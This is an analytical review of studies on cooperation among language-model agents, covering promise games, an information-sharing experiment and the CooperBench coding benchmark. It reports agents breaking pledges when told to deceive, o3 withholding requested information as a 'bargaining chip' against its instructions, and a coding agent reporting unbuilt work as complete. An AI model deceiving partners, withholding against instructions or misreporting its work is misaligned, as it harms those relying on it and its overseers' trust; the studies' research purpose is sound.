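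*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports public goods experiments in which reasoning models cooperated less well than traditional models. Agents could choose to join a group whose members could punish those who contributed little. Traditional models mostly joined, while most reasoning models stayed out. The reasoning models then had more free-riding and earned less, both individually and as groups. This is evidence of poor cooperation but not of broken promises, because an agent that stayed out had not promised to contribute.

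### Talk among agents and among people

Some agents keep almost all of their promises. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents based on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, exchanged a one-sentence message each round. Agents with a neutral role broke 1.1% of their pledges to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84%.

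In the games behind the 1.1%, the agents chose their moves before saying anything. The harness then told each agent what it had decided and asked what, if anything, it wanted to say. Neutral agents were therefore honest about a decision they had already made. The games didn't test the hard part of keeping a promise, which is standing by it when a better option appears.

The messages still helped honest agents cooperate. The researchers reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent could not tell whether its partner had defected on purpose. After both players had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. In one game, an agent announced that it would defect that round but hoped to cooperate afterward, and both players cooperated from the next round on.

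Messages also helped agents exploit others. In a four-player game, agents could either harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested.

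Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for the deceptive agents' intentions in their activations. A probe perfectly separated deliberate lies from pledges that failed only because of a random reversal, while a classifier given the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance. But only 25 of the 1,261 pledges failed because of a random reversal. The researchers also recorded the activations as the agent declared its move, so the probe may only have detected whether the agent was about to write "Cooperate" or "Defect".

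Two reviews of experiments cited by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010), found that conversation reliably increases cooperation among people in social dilemmas. If people cared only about their own payoffs, promises in a one-round dilemma would not be credible and shouldn't help. The results therefore suggest that talk works in some other way, perhaps because people dislike breaking their word or come to care about those they have talked to. In the dinner game, GPT-5.2 agents acted more like purely self-interested players than like the people in these experiments. They promised one another to order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one for ten rounds.

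The 56.6% figure is the share of assigned announcements that models broke, while the human reviews compare cooperation in groups that talk and groups that don't. These results therefore don't show that models keep their word less often than people do. A fair comparison would give people the same games, including announcements they hadn't made themselves and the instruction to maximize their payout. People might break many of those promises too.

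## An experiment in which helping costs nothing

In the promise games, an agent could often earn more by breaking its word. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment without that incentive. Ten agents need information from one another, they lose nothing by sending it, and each agent's prompt includes instructions to cooperate and to maximize the whole group's revenue. With most of the eight models, the group still earned far less than it could have.

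The researchers divide the failures into two kinds. An agent is unable to cooperate if it can't carry out the steps, for example because it asks the wrong partner or overlooks a request. It is unwilling if it could carry them out but does something else, such as withholding information to bargain with. A poor group result looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might help an unable agent, while an unwilling one may need a reason to cooperate.

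### One request from start to finish

Each group has ten copies of one model, which work for a fictional company over 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or the sales figures for a quarter, and each agent starts with only some of them. Every agent has two open tasks at a time, and each task requires four specific pieces. The harness credits $10,000 to the agent that submits a completed task.

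The paper's appendix prints a sample prompt for agent 4. One of its tasks requires market data for Regions 5 and 12, sales data for the second quarter and an analysis of customer segment 8. Agent 4 has the Region 12 data and the customer analysis. A directory in the prompt lists what the other agents hold, and agent 5 has both of the missing pieces. The task then takes three steps:

1. Agent 4 sends agent 5 a message asking for the two pieces.
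2. Agent 5 sends them, which is a separate action from sending a message. It keeps its own copies, and because agents can take any number of actions in a round, it doesn't use up a turn.
3. Agent 4 submits the task and receives a new one.

If the pieces arrive in time for agent 4 to submit in the round after its request, the cycle takes two rounds. Each agent can work on two tasks at once, so the most a group can complete is about

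10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 rounds / 2 rounds per cycle) = 200 tasks.

A program that played perfectly averaged 204, presumably because some cycles finished sooner. The researchers use this figure as the ceiling.

Agent 5 loses nothing by sending the pieces, but the resulting revenue goes to agent 4. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason either to send them or to withhold them. Agent 5's only reason to send them is the instruction to maximize the group's revenue.

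### How the eight models did

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 78.9% | 108.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 64.7% | 87.7% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50.4% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 45.8% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30.5% | 65.9% |
| o3 | 34 | 16.9% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.8% | 77.0% |

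The response rate compares the number of pieces agents sent with the number others requested. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces nobody asked for.

OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini, and the researchers conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. But eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the case that capable models cooperate less depends heavily on o3. Other parts of the ranking are what one would expect if capability helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, came last.

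The researchers also ran groups of 20 agents and report that efficiency collapsed, for example from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, but this seems to be an error caused by comparing figures from different formulas. Each figure for 20 agents is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, while the figures for ten agents were calculated another way. Dividing o3-mini's result for ten agents by 200 gives 51.4%, so its efficiency fell only slightly. DeepSeek-R1 did have serious trouble with the larger group, completing no more tasks with 20 agents than with ten, although the maximum had doubled.

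### Handing half of the exchange to a program

To find out why groups did badly, the researchers had a program take over one side of the exchange at a time.

In one condition, the program answered every request, so no agent could withhold anything. The model only had to ask the right agents for the right pieces and submit its tasks. A low score here would mean that the model could not do this.

In the other condition, the program made the requests, and the model had to send the pieces. The researchers interpret a low score here as unwillingness if the model did well when the program answered. The table shows the results for seven of the models as shares of the ceiling.

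| Model | No automation | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3 came close to the ceiling when it only had to ask and submit, so it understood the task and could do that part of the job. Its groups failed when the pieces had to come from other o3 agents.

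Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It did well when the program sent the requests for pieces, but badly when it had to send them itself. Flash agents responded to 93.8% of the program's requests but only 65.9% of requests from other Flash agents. Many of the agents' requests were probably faulty, for instance because they went to an agent that didn't have the piece.

The experiment also removes several ways a willing agent can fail. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) says that sharing information requires a message format that preserves what the partner needs, a sender that picks out the relevant evidence, and a recipient that uses it correctly. In this experiment, each task lists the pieces it needs by name, so the sender doesn't have to judge what is relevant, although it would in a real project. The recipient only has to hand the pieces in.

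Sending still takes some skill, because an agent has to read all of its requests, match each one to the right piece and recipient, and write the action in the correct format. A low score when the program makes the requests could therefore mean that the model was unable to keep up with them.

### o3-mini did worse when it had less to do

The researchers group o3-mini with o3 and GPT-5-mini as models limited by cooperation, not competence. Its results without automation make this doubtful. When o3-mini agents wrote their own requests, their response rate was 94.6% and they completed half of the ceiling. When the program took over the requests, they completed only 17.2%. If o3-mini had been holding information back all along, better requests should have left its score the same or raised it. (Another appendix table gives a response rate of 70.5% for what seem to be the same runs, but even a model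 with that rate had no obvious reason to become less helpful.)

o3-mini didn't stop helping when the program made the requests, either. Its response rate was still 76.5%. The number of completed tasks fell much further because a single missing piece holds up a whole task. Suppose an agent needs four pieces from others, and treat the response rate as the chance that each one arrives. The chance of getting all four is then 0.946⁴, or about 80%, without automation and 0.765⁴, or about 34%, with it. This is only a rough guide, since a late piece delays a task without ruining it, but it shows how a group can lose more than half of its output while its agents still answer three requests out of four.

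o3-mini's response rate may have been lower because it received too many requests. Multiplying the average number of messages per task by the number of tasks gives roughly 450 messages per run without automation and 820 when the program made the requests. Unanswered requests may have piled up until o3-mini could no longer keep track of them. Alternatively, the program may have repeated unanswered requests, in which case the failure would have caused the extra messages. Either way, both Gemini models handled automated requests well.

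Newer models can handle far more messages than this. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, organize up to 20 meetings at once, with five invitees per meeting and two rounds of replies. With all the replies in its context, the model proposed a time that someone had already rejected in about 11% of cases, almost as low as when it saw only the conversation it needed. When limited memory made the harness drop the oldest replies, the rate rose to 97%. These agents no longer had the rejection in their context, though an agent that keeps asking for a time its partner has rejected may look stubborn.

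Automation made little difference to o3, which did badly whether the requests came from a program or from other o3 agents. Its response rate was about the same, at 60.1% and 61.7%. But response rates are a poor measure of willingness. Without automation, o3 had a higher response rate than GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-R1 but completed fewer than half as many tasks as either. When the program answered the requests, GPT-5-mini's response rate was still only 74.0%, although nobody was refusing.

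### What the agents wrote in private

In every round, each agent also wrote "private thoughts" about its strategy, which the other agents couldn't see. The researchers searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases about waiting for a reply, because waiting could be innocent. They found a match in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and less than 3% of every other model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had none.

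o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". In another thought, it planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, planned to answer its partners' requests first in order to build goodwill.

The remark about retaining information suggests that o3 may have misunderstood the rules. A sender keeps its copy, so o3 had nothing to lose by sharing. But the prompt uses the word "transfer", which could be taken to mean giving the information up. If o3 read it that way, it was protecting its own tasks from a loss that wouldn't have happened, which is different from withholding information it knew it would keep. It could have corrected the mistake after sending its first piece, because the piece would still have been on its list.

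Waiting for others to go first is also much more harmful when everyone does it, because ten agents that each hold back until they get a reply can wait for one another indefinitely, while a single such agent causes a short delay. o3's groups completed 15 tasks in runs of 10 rounds, 34 in runs of 20 and 80 in runs of 30, so their output grew faster than the number of rounds. This would make sense if the agents gradually stopped waiting for one another, although the results of the longest runs varied a lot.

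A phrase search can misclassify what a model writes, as it did in Wang's poker study. For example, it might count "I have no reason to withhold this" as a thought about withholding. Such errors probably don't explain the whole difference between 39.3% and zero, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

The order of the text is another problem. The researchers describe the thoughts as reasoning that the agents generate before choosing their actions, but in the prompt's sample responses, the actions come first and the thoughts come last. If the models followed the samples, each thought explained actions that the model had already written. It could still affect later rounds, because the harness copied earlier thoughts into the next prompt. An agent that had once written about leverage would keep seeing that idea.

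The prompt gave the task a financial frame, although there were no prices. It placed the agents in a company, told them to maximize revenue and showed a board with each agent's earnings in dollars. A model could easily have read the board as a competitive ranking, despite the instruction to cooperate. The researchers, who described the environment as having no "market mechanics or financial framing", were struck that o3 and GPT-5-mini began to talk about trade and bargaining.

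Only 0.1% of o3-mini's thoughts matched the search, which is evidence against unwillingness. This evidence is weaker because o3-mini averaged 27 tasks in the runs that produced these thoughts but 103 in the main results, so the researchers must have taken at least some of the thoughts from other runs.

o3's thoughts and actions were consistent with each other. It planned to hold information back and its groups were short of information. In the dinner game, GPT-5.2 agents promised one thing and did another, but o3's failure here was that it adopted a plan that conflicted with its instructions. A comparison of o3's private plans with its actions would have found little wrong.

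### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

The researchers then tried three changes, each meant to deal with a different cause of failure.

The first added an explicit policy to the general goal in the prompt. Agents were to request everything they needed, send information to anyone who requested it, and submit each task as soon as they had all the pieces. The second paid the sender of each piece a $1,000 bonus, 10% of the value of a task. The third hid the revenue board, public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, in case comparisons with other agents were making the models competitive.

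| Tasks completed | No change | Explicit policy | Bonus for sending | Hidden scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

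The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the explicit policy raised it by 83%. The researchers see instructions as the remedy for models that struggle to act, and a small reward as the remedy for models that hold back.

The results fit this account well for o3 and poorly for the other models. The explicit policy helped more than the bonus did for every model except o3, including GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the researchers had classified as limited by cooperation. They also cite GPT-5-mini's improvement under the explicit policy as an example of instructions helping a model limited by competence, which contradicts their classification. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of a model that couldn't manage its requests, improved by only 21% when the prompt spelled out the steps.

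The remedies also overlap. The explicit policy tells agents to send what others request, so it could change the behavior of an agent that was holding back as well as a confused one. The bonus makes it clear that the company wants agents to share, and it could correct o3's possible belief that sending was costly. The bonus is also not that small, since a task can require four pieces from other agents, and the bonuses for one task can add up to $4,000, or 40% of what the task earns.

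Hiding the scores helped GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and both weaker OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%. The researchers suggest that strong cooperators use public information to coordinate. Because they removed three things at once, the gains may have come from removing the revenue board or the thoughts. Removing only the board would show whether the models had been reacting to a competition the prompt seemed to set up.

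Of the three models the researchers grouped as unwilling, only o3 shows consistent evidence of unwillingness across the automated exchanges, the private thoughts and the bonus. o3-mini looks more like it had trouble keeping up with requests. GPT-5-mini falls between the two. It sometimes talked about leverage, but instructions improved its performance more than money did.

### Withholding in other tasks and newer models

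Agents may hold information back less often in other systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 484 communication failures. In only 29 of them, an agent or part of the system failed to pass on relevant information clearly. In another 189, agents contributed little or nothing useful. The labels don't record motives, so either group could include some unwilling agents.

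Agents also withhold information when they aren't bargaining. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own choice and leave out evidence that pointed the team to the correct answer. An agent that has settled on the wrong answer may sincerely consider the other evidence irrelevant. That can't explain the withholding in the company experiment, where a partner had asked for the piece of information by name.

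All eight models in that experiment date from 2025, and it doesn't seem to have been repeated with newer ones. In Anthropic's simulations with 10 to 80 coding agents, none of its models shared much code, although Claude Sonnet 5 combined direct collaboration with a high share of merged work. Without something like the automated requests, it is hard to know whether the other models were unwilling to share code or didn't see when it would help.

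*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer to the free-help experiment, though helping is not free in its game. An agent can either answer its own question and earn 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe, then post a warning. If the partner avoids the unsafe option, the team earns a reward. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behavior and varied how much of the team reward went to the helper.

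With a fee of 0.10, an agent loses 0.45 in total by helping. If its share of the team reward is also 0.45, it breaks even, while its partner gains 0.55. An agent in the company experiment is in a similar position, because it neither gains nor loses by sending a piece.

| Model | Helped when 0.05 worse off | Helped when breaking even | Helped when 0.05 better off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
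| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra almost never helped when it broke even and almost always helped for a gain of 0.05. o3 responded to the bonus similarly but less strongly. All three models identified the better-paying option in at least 99.7% of cases, so they weren't confused about the payoffs. But Malenfant made each agent's own payoff its objective, so Nemotron broke no instruction by declining to help. o3 did break an instruction when it declined, because its instructions were to maximize the group's revenue.

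Malenfant treats understanding the payoffs, following the assigned objective and being willing to cooperate as three separate properties. Anthropic's Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly and still helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping its partner from an unsafe choice. Helping in these cases was a mistake under its assigned objective, but it shows that the model was willing to cooperate.

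That willingness didn't carry over when both partners were live agents. In that version, Fable 5 looked up the hidden danger 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero and 5.6% when it was 0.15. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the fee.

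## Two coding agents working on one codebase

An agent in the company experiment only had to collect four pieces of information and hand them in. Programmers who share a codebase have a harder job, because their changes have to work together even though nobody can fully see what the others are writing. CooperBench, the January 2026 benchmark that produced the GUID exchange, tests whether two agents can do this. With all five models that Khatua and colleagues tried, two agents sharing the work completed fewer tasks than one agent doing all of it.

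### How a task works

CooperBench has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. The researchers started with 34 real changes proposed to these libraries. They wrote a pool of related features around each change that a team might want at the same time. Any two features from the same pool make a task, so a pool of six features gives 15 tasks.

The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines. The researchers also wrote a combined solution for each pool of features and confirmed that it passed the tests for every feature, so the two features in a task are always compatible. However, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks, so agents that don't coordinate are likely to write conflicting code.

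Each task has four stages:

1. The agents start with identical copies of the code in separate workspaces. Each receives a description of its own feature but not of its partner's.
2. They write code and can message each other whenever they like.
3. A program merges their edits. It begins with an ordinary merge in Git, the standard tool for combining versions of code, which reports a conflict if both agents changed the same place. If the merged code doesn't pass the tests, the program tries keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines. As a last resort, it uses a small language model trained to repair trivial conflicts.
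4. The program runs the tests for both features, which the agents have never seen. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them.

One task involves Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates. Jinja has a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by state. Agent 1 had to add an option called "case_sensitive", off by default, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different states. Agent 2 had to add an option called "reverse", which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the short list of inputs at the top of the function, so the agents had to edit the same place.

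The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and file paths. They agreed that agent 1 would edit lines 1161–1230 and that agent 2 would then add its option after agent 1's. But agent 2 couldn't see agent 1's edits, so it added both options to its own copy to avoid a merge conflict. It then told agent 1 that "case_sensitive" was on by default. Agent 1 had correctly turned it off in its own copy, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

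Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents never discussed the default value. But by their own account, agent 1 said the option should match another Jinja function, where it is off by default, and agent 2's message gave the opposite value. The agents seem to have had enough information to catch the mistake, but they didn't compare what they had been told.

### The coordination gap

To see how much the pairs lost by working together, the researchers also gave both features to a single agent. The single agent's score is the solo baseline, and the coordination gap is that baseline minus the pair's score.

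| Model | One agent | Two agents | Coordination gap | Share of solo score lost | Share lost, adjusted for difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 points | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 points | 45% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 points | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 8 points | 38% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 2 points | 27% | 32% |

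The paper's summaries of these results are hard to reconcile. Its introduction gives GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 25% when two agents work together, around 50% below the solo baseline, which is a rounded version of the first two rows. Its abstract gives an average drop of 30% across all five models. That figure matches neither the average drop in percentage points, about 15, nor the average share of the solo score lost, about 43%.

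The last column may explain the 30%. To calculate it, the researchers graded each task's difficulty by how many of the models solved it alone, then weighted every level equally. By this measure, each model lost at least 32% of its solo score, and all of them together lost 41%. In the version published at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which fits the data better.

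They also found that the gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. They suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when the coding is easy, but not when it is harder. The gap has to be small on the hardest tasks, however, because tasks are classed as very hard when few or no models can solve them alone, which leaves pairs little room to do worse than a single agent. Qwen3 30B's gap of 2 points likewise reflects weak coding more than good teamwork.

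Even when two agents coordinate well, the pair can fail because one of them writes bad code. The October version therefore looks only at tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. Even the best models failed about half of these as a pair. Some of those failures may still be coding failures, since an agent that builds a feature once may fail on another attempt. But if each agent could repeat its success 90% of the time, only 19% of pairs would fail for this reason, so it doesn't explain a failure rate of about half.

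The size of the gap also depends on the harness. In May 2026, CooperBench reported that teams with a more structured harness passed 61% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent.

In a smaller experiment, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The experiment used 46 tasks from three sets. These tasks must have been unusually easy, because 68.6% is more than double any model's overall score for pairs. None of the three percentages equals a whole number of successes out of 46, so the groups of different sizes may not have attempted the same tasks.

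Some of the decline may have come from the number of features, since the benchmark's design implies that each extra agent brought another feature to get right. If each feature had an 82.8% chance of working, regardless of the others, two features would both work 68.6% of the time, three would all work 56.8% of the time and four 47.1%. The larger groups did worse than that, so the agents probably did get in each other's way, but that interference accounts for only about 17 of the 39 points lost between two agents and four.

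### Messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks with messaging turned off to test whether messages helped. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Claude pairs passed 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without, and no model showed a statistically significant difference. Yet agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messaging, and four of the five models had fewer merge conflicts when they could send messages.

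Much of the benefit disappeared because of how the benchmark merges code. The table shows how many tasks the pairs passed after each stage of merging.

| Stage | GPT-5, no messages | GPT-5, messages | Claude, no messages | Claude, messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Git merge | 13.9% | 20.4% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Keeping both agents' lines | 26.7% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Repair by a small model | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

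With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half and Claude's by more than a third, while the other three models gained little or nothing. The advantage vanished when the benchmark resolved conflicts by keeping both agents' lines. For example, if each agent inserts a new function at the same spot, Git reports a conflict, but keeping both functions resolves it without any discussion. The messages seem to have prevented mainly conflicts of this kind. They would still have helped a GPT-5 or Claude team that relied on ordinary merges, although Stanford HAI reports that communication had almost no impact on results.

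Code can merge without conflicts and still be wrong. In one task, two agents were adding steps to a function that prepares images. One agent would rotate each photo according to the orientation data stored in the file, and the other would then crop it. They agreed on the order, both said they expected no conflicts, and Git found none. But the merged function didn't contain the rotation step, so the tests received an image with its width and height swapped.

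Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination, which is agreeing where to edit, from semantic coordination, which is agreeing what the code should do. They argue that agents are good at spatial coordination but neglect semantic coordination. The two Jinja agents fit this description well, since they negotiated line numbers at length but ended up with opposite defaults.

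However, the prompt probably encouraged the agents to focus on where they would edit. Its instructions were to share their approach early "with specific line ranges", divide files into sections that don't overlap and prevent any merge conflicts. It had no equivalent instruction to agree on names, default values or behavior. The researchers had added instructions to address failures they saw with earlier versions, and they report that prompt changes brought only marginal improvements. But most of those additions were about avoiding conflicts, so this result doesn't show how well the agents would do with instructions to confirm what each piece of code should do.

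The same instruction may explain why agents duplicated each other's work. In both the GUID task and the Jinja task, an agent put its partner's part into its own branch, apparently to avoid a conflict, and got the copy slightly wrong. These agents were trying to follow the prompt. A rule against writing any part of the partner's feature might have helped them more than a warning about conflicts.

Many of the messages were also poor. A language model searched the conversations for three kinds of problem and flagged a problem only if it could quote clear evidence. Depending on the model, up to 37% of conversations contained needless repetition, up to 21% contained a question that got no useful answer, and up to 7% contained a false claim about the code. Some repetition was to be expected because the prompt required every agent to send a final status update, even if its partner already knew what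 it had done.

The agents sometimes communicated well. In one successful run, an agent offered its partner a choice of two complete ways to divide the work, each specifying who would write which class and who would handle the shared file. In another run, one agent named the lines it would change, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its code after them. Khatua and colleagues found such exchanges rare overall and largely absent from failed runs. Conflicts are still possible with boundaries this exact, although the paper claims otherwise. As Khatua and colleagues explain in their account of the Jinja task, Git compares blocks of lines, so it can report a conflict between edits to neighboring lines even if the agents never changed the same line.

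### Fifty failures examined by hand

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each pair's failure to one of three causes. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each cause's share of the failures, assuming the 50 runs were a random sample.

| Cause | Failures | Share | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent ignored what its partner had told it | 21 | 42% | 29–56% |
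| An agent didn't do what it had promised | 16 | 32% | 21–46% |
| The agents communicated poorly | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

Khatua and colleagues give an example of an agent ignoring its partner. The first agent announced that it would add a registry of filters to a file, and the second replied that its own code would call a function from that registry. By their account, the second agent then kept working as if its partner's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed. This resembles the gap between prediction and play in the repeated games, because the agent correctly stated what its partner would do and then acted on a different assumption.

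Their example of poor communication is simpler. An agent asked its partner which of several approaches it preferred and never got an answer. Both agents continued working from their own assumptions.

In the example of a broken promise, an agent told its partner that it would "add bypass check at lines 100-104", at the start of a function called "get". A bypass is code that lets a program skip some of its usual steps. The agent later reported that the implementation was complete and put a check mark beside "Added bypass() context manager method". Its partner trusted the report and built on it, but the bypass code was missing after the merge.

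This looks like a false report, but the merge may have dropped the code, as may have happened with the function that ended up with only one of its two promised parameters. The agent may also have written only part of the code. It promised a check inside "get" but reported a method called "bypass", which presumably switches the bypass on. It could have written that method, reported it truthfully and forgotten the check that makes it work.

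Khatua and colleagues emphasize that the partner couldn't check the promise, because it had no access to the agent's branch and the agent didn't paste the new code into a message.

The sample of 50 failures is too small to rank the causes. The plausible ranges overlap enough that broken promises could be more common than ignored messages. Assigning the causes also required judgment, since the researchers had to infer them from conversations and code. These figures can't be shares of all failures, because all 50 failures have a coordination-related cause, while many pairs must have failed because of ordinary coding mistakes, given that GPT-5 failed 52% of the tasks even when it worked alone.

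The researchers had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms of every failed run. The most common were work overlap, where both agents built the same thing (33.2%), and incompatible designs (29.7%). Human experts independently labeled 50 runs and agreed with GPT-5 on 48. This agreement is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the definitions as a person would, but it doesn't validate the three causes, which GPT-5 didn't assign.

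The symptoms support the figure for broken promises much less than they support the other two. The researchers associate poor communication with repetition and unanswered questions, which make up 23.4% of the symptoms, close to the 26% they found by hand. They associate broken promises with claims that the partner can't check and false reports of completion, which make up only 8.0% of the symptoms, a quarter of the 32% they found by hand.

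One reason for the difference is that the category of broken promises includes agents that failed to set up an agreement their partner could check, even if they did what they had said they would do. Another is that a broken promise may show up as something else, such as an incompatible design. We therefore can't conclude that a third of failed pairs contained an agent that went back on its word.

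### Do agents trust each other too little?

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents fail to update their picture of a partner from its messages because developers train models to look for evidence and be cautious about claims they can't verify. That caution is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but an agent that can't see its partner's branch has to take the partner's word for what is there. The researchers call this the "trust paradox".

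The paper doesn't test this idea, and several of its examples count against it. The partner in the bypass case believed a report that it should have questioned. Agent 1 in the Jinja task received a message with the wrong default and didn't object. A suspicious agent would have asked to see the code, and its partner could have pasted it into a message. These agents seem to have been too trusting or inattentive.

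Researchers could directly test whether training has made models distrust claims they can't verify. They would send agents the same claim about a partner's code, with and without a note from the harness confirming that the code is in the partner's branch. If distrust is the problem, agents should act on the confirmed claim more often. If they ignore both versions equally, the problem is probably not distrust.

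Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, gave Stanford HAI a broader explanation. He said developers train models "not to use language in a social manner", so the models write fluently but don't use their messages to get things done with a partner. HAI adds that this fluency often hid failures instead of resolving them. Unanswered questions and repetitive updates fit his description, but an overloaded model, like the o3-mini agents that received too many requests, could also produce them. To test Zhu's account, researchers would need to train a model on cooperative work and see whether it communicated better. Zhu and his colleagues recommend this kind of training.

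### The same problem in a newer model

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that helps separate these explanations. The main model was Claude Opus 4.8, much newer than the models in the original CooperBench study. In 50 of the test's tasks, two people had independently requested changes to the same code. Both requests were reasonable and a careful programmer could satisfy them together, but merging two separate solutions wouldn't work.

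| Arrangement | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% |
| Two agents in turn | 54% |

The gap between one agent and two was still large, and a message channel alone did little to close it. The pairs improved greatly when the researchers gave each agent its partner's request word for word and told them to solve both together. The agents could have sent each other these requests themselves. With both requests, 85% of pairs decided who would own the disputed code, and the share of runs with conflicts fell from 67% to 18%. In 15% of conversations, though, one agent did everything and the other withdrew.

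In 88% of conversations about these tasks, the agents discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement on names, inputs or ownership. But across all of the tasks, they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. The agents in this experiment had to check for messages themselves, and they did so mainly at the beginning and end of their work. Unread messages can't explain the failures in CooperBench, where the harness puts each message into the partner's prompt.

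Mediratta and colleagues also found that agents often tried to keep their agreements and failed anyway. Some settled on a good joint design, then caused a conflict by changing the order of a file's imports or the style of its quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. In 58% of the failures on conflicting requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no merged version passed both sets. An evaluator who saw only the failed merge could easily mistake these cases for broken promises.

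When the agents worked in turn, with the second starting from the first's finished files, success rose from 16% to 54%. This supports the explanation that agents fail because they can't see each other's work, but seeing the files wasn't the only change, since the first agent had also stopped editing them.

When the researchers also showed each agent a history of its partner's edits, the share of handoffs in which it overwrote those edits doubled from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the edits with their own request, mistook them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. Distrust of unverifiable claims can't explain the overwriting, because the agents could see the edits directly.

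### Can people do better?

In their January paper, Khatua and colleagues contrasted their results with human teams, where they said adding teammates usually raises productivity. They repeated the contrast in a workshop abstract that spring, but gave no measurements of human teams in either, so nobody could tell at that point whether people would have found the tasks just as difficult. Two programmers who couldn't see each other's code might also have struggled.

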